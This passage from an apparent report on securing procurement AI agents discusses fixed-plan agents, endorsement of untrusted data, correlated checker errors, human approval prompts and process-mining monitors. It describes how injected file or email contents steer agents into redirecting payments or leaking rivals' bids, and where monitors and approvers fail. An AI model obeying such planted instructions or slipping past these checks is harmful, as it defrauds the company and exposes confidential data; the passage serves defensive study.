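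Suppose the manufacturer wants an agent to handle letters from suppliers about existing orders. The planner can write a program in which the reader sorts each letter into one of four groups: a delay, a substitute part, a new bank account, or anything else. The supplier can then influence which branch the program takes. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. It is acceptable if each branch is safe even when a liar triggers it. A delay could alert the production planner, and a new bank account could open a case for a buyer to phone the supplier. A branch that changed the account directly would be unsafe.

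The list of branches must also stay short. When Garby and colleagues gave CaMeL the task of reading a file and following its instructions precisely, the planner wrote a loop with a branch for every available tool. The plan was fixed in advance, as the design requires, but the file's contents determined which branches ran. Whoever wrote the file could therefore make the agent do almost anything, and an attack succeeded in two runs without policies.

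When placing an order, the agent should buy from the cheapest supplier, but the prices are untrusted, so a strict integrity rule blocks every order. Girrens and Wang suggest more precise labels and endorsement after an explicit check. The manufacturer could endorse a price if it is a number within a plausible range, comes from a supplier already in the register, and leads to an order below a set limit. A dishonest supplier could still win an order with a false price, but the price would not affect which account receives the money.

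Endorsement recovers much of the lost work. In Garby and colleagues' tests with Qwen3.7-plus, their agent completed 75 percent of the banking tasks when its planner could endorse data, and 62.5 percent when it could not. But endorsement also made the two successful attacks possible. In both, a user told the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file after an attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labels can mark the file as untrusted, but they can't show whether its author is honest, so once the planner endorses the file, the attacker decides who gets paid.

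For the bank register and the rivals' bids, strict rules are worth the inconvenience, because legitimate exceptions are rare and a mistake is expensive. For sorting letters and ranking offers, the manufacturer can allow suppliers a limited influence. Neither approach copes with a letter that nobody foresaw, such as one from a supplier whose factory has flooded and who proposes that a sister company deliver half the order. Peters-Gill and colleagues traced most of CaMeL's failures on ordinary tasks to this kind of problem, where the need for another step became clear only after the program had started. An ordinary agent could work out what to do with the letter, but a forged letter could steer it just as easily. An agent with a fixed plan passes the letter to a buyer. That adds little work if most of the mail is routine, but a manufacturer whose suppliers mostly write about exceptions would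 save little by using the agent.

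## Approval by a second agent or a person, and process monitoring

A buyer who receives an unusual letter from an agent can help detect an attack. Separation of duties likewise relies on a second party to approve sensitive steps, such as changing a bank account. In an agentic workflow, the second party may be another agent, which is cheaper than an employee.

### Two agents that make the same mistake

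Suppose the manufacturer adds a checking agent, which must approve every change of bank account before the records agent makes it. Suppose also that a thief's email misleads the intake agent and the checking agent 2 percent of the time each (an invented figure). If their errors are independent, the email gets past both in 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 of cases, or 4 times in 10,000. But if both agents run on the same model and read the same email, wording that misleads one will probably mislead the other. At worst, the checking agent errs whenever the intake agent does, and the email gets past both 200 times in 10,000, as often as it would get past the intake agent alone.

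Many pairs will fall somewhere in between. If each agent errs with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their errors (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always coincide), the probability that both err is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

With p = 0.02, a correlation of 0.1 gives a joint failure rate of 0.24 percent, six times the independent figure, and a correlation of 0.5 gives 1.02 percent. A company cannot work out this correlation from the two agents' separate attack success rates. It has to run the same attacks against both and count how often they fail together.

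Research on ordinary mistakes suggests that ρ is rarely close to zero. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, especially if they share a developer or an architecture, and that more accurate models make more similar errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. These models were not under attack, so the figures do not belong in the formula above, but they are a reason not to assume that a checker from a different vendor is independent.

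When AI models check payments, the records they read may matter more than who built the models. Zanolini (2026, *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*) tested models that each checked a payment against one of three records: the invoice email, the company's own supplier record or the supplier's portal. Each attack that reliably got a fraudulent payment approved came through a single record and fooled only the models that read it. Requiring approvals based on at least two records was as safe as the best rule that counted votes, and blocked 0.9 percent of correct payments instead of 7.4 percent.

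The checking agent should therefore not read the thief's email or the intake agent's account of it. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), a paper on software written by agents, likewise argues that a second agent reduces shared error only if it does not inherit the first one's interpretation, for instance by reading its rationale. If the intake agent reports that finance has confirmed the account, a checker that relies on this report has not independently verified the confirmation.

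Choosing what the checker should read instead is harder. Old invoices and the contract list only the old account, so they can show that an account is new but not who owns it. To find out, somebody has to call the supplier on a phone number that was on file before the email arrived. If the buyer who calls wrongly confirms a fraudulent account 1 percent of the time, and the thief's email doesn't influence the call, the fraud succeeds in 0.02 × 0.01 of cases, or 2 in 10,000.

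A fixed rule can add another check just before payment. Suppliers often print their bank details on their invoices, and a conventional program can compare these with the register. In attack B, the real supplier's invoice gives the old account while the register contains the thief's, so the program holds the payment. Persuasive wording can't change that result, but a thief who also forges the invoice can pass the check, and the program can't make the comparison if the invoice has no bank details.

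Using separate agents still helps against stolen credentials, because a thief who steals the records agent's credential can change an account but cannot approve the change. This justifies keeping the two agents separate, but it does not justify counting their decisions as two independent judgements.

### What a human approver needs to see

The manufacturer could instead ask an employee to approve the change. OpenAI advises showing reviewers the effect, resource and destination of an action, not just the name of a familiar service. A prompt that reads "Update supplier record?" does not do this. A better prompt would show that all future payments to this supplier will go to a different account, list both account numbers, and note that the new one comes from an unconfirmed email.

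The last detail matters because an action can look harmless even when the approver sees its effect, resource and destination. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user wants an agent to check supplier invoices and give an outside auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so the approver can see the problem only by connecting the file to the rows it came from and to the user's restriction.

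Hossain and colleagues tested how much the display helps by giving each of 80 volunteers one of four kinds of approval prompt. Each volunteer decided whether to approve 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| What the approver saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
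| Also the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, arranged to state the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the information at all. Stating the consequence led to an estimated 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful approvals than showing the full log, but this benefit is uncertain because the 95 percent interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Even with the best display, people approved almost one in four harmful requests. When a violation depended on a connection across several steps, each of the two fuller displays led to 7 harmful approvals out of 30.

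The program that tracked where each file came from could also block actions without asking anyone. In a separate test with one agent, automatic blocking reduced the number of runs that ended in harm from 52 to 6 out of 120, while the number of completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 to 100. A company that can track its data this well should let the program block the clear cases and ask employees to review only the doubtful ones.

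The agent must not write the description that the approver reads. In most scenarios of the competition described earlier, the agent's final reply looked normal after a successful attack. After attack A, the intake agent could truthfully report that it had answered Supplier 1's question about its quote. The purchasing manager needs to see the reply itself, with a warning from software outside the model that the reply contains a price from Supplier 2. The approval should cover only the exact action on the screen. If the account number changes afterwards, the system has to ask for approval again.

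### Fatigue, and checking the wrong thing

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to decide on every action approved 40.3 percent of these out-of-task actions. Another group wrote standing rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. They approved 66.8 percent of the out-of-task actions they then had to decide on.

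The rule writers answered fewer prompts than the first group (10.9 on average, compared with 18), so the number of prompts does not explain why they approved more. The comparison is loose because they decided only on actions that their own rules had left open. None of the seven actions was an attack, and some looked helpful, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone allowed. Still, a purchasing department that sets its policy to "ask" only postpones the decision, and its staff may be no stricter when prompted.

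A session of about eleven minutes cannot show how months of routine approvals affect people. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review had contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of those 105, the agent's actions went through automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not explain what the command would do. Some users choose automatic approval because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts in a session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A system should therefore not conclude from fifty approvals that the buyer wants the next action to go through automatically.

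This research shows that people avoid or skim prompts, but not how quickly their attention declines. On that question, Hossain and colleagues cite older work showing that people tend to accept consent dialogs without much thought when the dialogs resemble familiar boilerplate. The researchers expect habituation to become the main danger when violations are rare. Half the requests their volunteers saw were harmful, while a buyer might see one harmful request a year.

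Attentive people can also check the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw agents whose work contained hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected the results, but none of these checks could have revealed a silent defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although they found far more defects in some tasks than in others. A better display may make this mismatch worse. One display tested in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) increased people's confidence, especially when they were wrong.

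In attack B, a conscientious buyer might read the thief's email twice, check the supplier's name and the format of the account number, and approve the change, even though none of these checks provides evidence of who owns the account. The manufacturer could replace the approve button with an empty field where the buyer types the account number that the supplier gives over the phone. The system would make the change only if this number matched the requested one. A lazy buyer could still copy the number from the email, but would have to do so deliberately.

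Such a procedure is practical for a few account changes a month, but not for every reply to a supplier. If the intake agent sent 200 replies a day, reviewing each for half a minute would take an hour and forty minutes, and the reviewer would soon start skimming. For attack A, the separate sessions and data labels described earlier are a better main defence than having an employee review every reply.

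### Comparing the log with the process

Monitoring interrupts people only when something looks wrong. Calvanese and colleagues propose using process mining to monitor security in real time, and they cite work on compliance with data protection policies as support. That work supports checking a log against rules but does not test this method against attackers.

The basic technique is conformance checking, which Rehse, Grohs and colleagues (2025), in *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking*, explain. An event log records which activity happened, when, and in which case, such as a particular order. All the events of one case form a trace. A process model describes the sequences that the company allows. Conformance checking compares the two in one of three main ways:

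- Rule-based checking derives rules from the model, such as "a confirmation must come before an update", and lists the traces that break them.
- Token replay runs each trace through the model step by step and notes where a required step is missing.
- Alignment finds the allowed sequence closest to the trace, then counts the steps that appear in only one of them.

Suppose the manufacturer's model for a change of account has four steps: receive the request, confirm it by phone, update the register and notify the supplier. One trace lacks the phone call, so its closest alignment with the model has three matching steps and one deviation. If nothing matched, the three recorded steps and the four prescribed ones would all count as deviations, making seven. The trace's fitness, or degree of conformance, is therefore 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86. If the other 999 cases that year conformed perfectly, the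 fitness of the whole log would be 0.9999. A manager who watched only that average would miss the skipped phone call, so a security monitor should raise an alarm when particular steps are missing.

Agents make process monitoring harder because they choose some of their own steps. If 5 percent of 1,000 monthly cases departed from the process model for legitimate reasons, someone would have to investigate 50 false alarms a month and would tire of them, just as approvers tire of prompts. A few strict rules about bank details and payments are more useful than a complete model of how an agent should handle its mail.

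The two attacks also leave different amounts of time for a check. In attack B, weeks pass between the change of account and the payment, so even a nightly check could prevent the loss. In attack A, the bids are disclosed as soon as the reply is sent, so a later check can only identify what the manufacturer has lost.

### What the log has to record

Attack B leaves the same log entries as a legitimate change of account, so if the process model does not require a phone call, both have a fitness of 1. Requiring the call helps only if the log links it to the account number. Otherwise, a buyer's call to the same supplier about a late delivery could satisfy the requirement.

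Conformance checking can take such data into account. *Declarative Guideline Conformance Checking of Clinical Treatments* (2022) uses the term "incorrect synchronous move" for a step that happens in the right place but violates a condition on its data, which describes the update in attack B. *Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models* (2015) combines conditions on order, time and data in one rule. With such a rule, the manufacturer could require an employee to have confirmed the same account number by phone in the week before any update. But most research has concentrated on the order of steps. A review, *Conformance checking* (2020), counted 31 articles on order alone and six that also considered matters such as time, roles or data. According to Rehse and colleagues, companies still make little use of conformance checking of any kind.

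Attack A does not change a single step. The intake agent receives a quote, reads the bids and sends a reply, as it does every day. What a monitor can find depends on how much the log contains:

| What the log records | Attack B | Attack A |
|---|---|---|
| Step, time, case and agent | Looks like an honest change | Looks like an ordinary reply |
| Also the values used | The change looks honest, but a later invoice may give a different account | Visible if a program compares the reply with the rivals' bids |
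| Also where each value came from | Visible, because the number came from an unconfirmed email | Visible, because the reply contains another supplier's price |

In *Agent Behavior Mining*, Vu, Körner and colleagues (2026) designed a log format for agents that works with existing process mining tools. It records prompts, model calls, handovers between agents, and tool calls with their arguments. They tried it on 371 runs of a simulated coffee shop with four agents and asked 18 practitioners how useful the results were, but the answers do not measure how many attacks the format would catch. In the supplier example, the format would capture the new account number as an argument of the update, but the manufacturer would still have to add a field for where the number came from.

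Software outside the agent has to fill in that field, as with the origin attribute in access control. This is fairly easy for an account number, because a program can search everything the agent has read for the same digits and find the thief's email. Prices are harder to trace, since two suppliers may quote the same figure, and a reply can reveal a rival's price without containing it.

Finding the number in the email shows where it came from, but not why the agent used it. *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) is a conceptual design without test results. It requires more than timing to link an action to a source: the log must identify the source, contain evidence that its content reached the agent, and show a path from there to the action. It also distinguishes a step that nobody observed from one that the monitor could not have observed. If the record of the phone call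 is missing, the buyer may have skipped the call, or the phone system may have failed to log it. The manufacturer should hold the payment either way, but only the possibility of a skipped call is a reason to question the buyer.

A log of every message would contain confidential bids. The manufacturer can instead record a message's identifier next to each value and keep the text in the mail system, where the existing access rules apply. An auditor with the right permission can then trace an account number back to the email, and an agent that reads the log to answer a supplier's question will not find rivals' prices in it.
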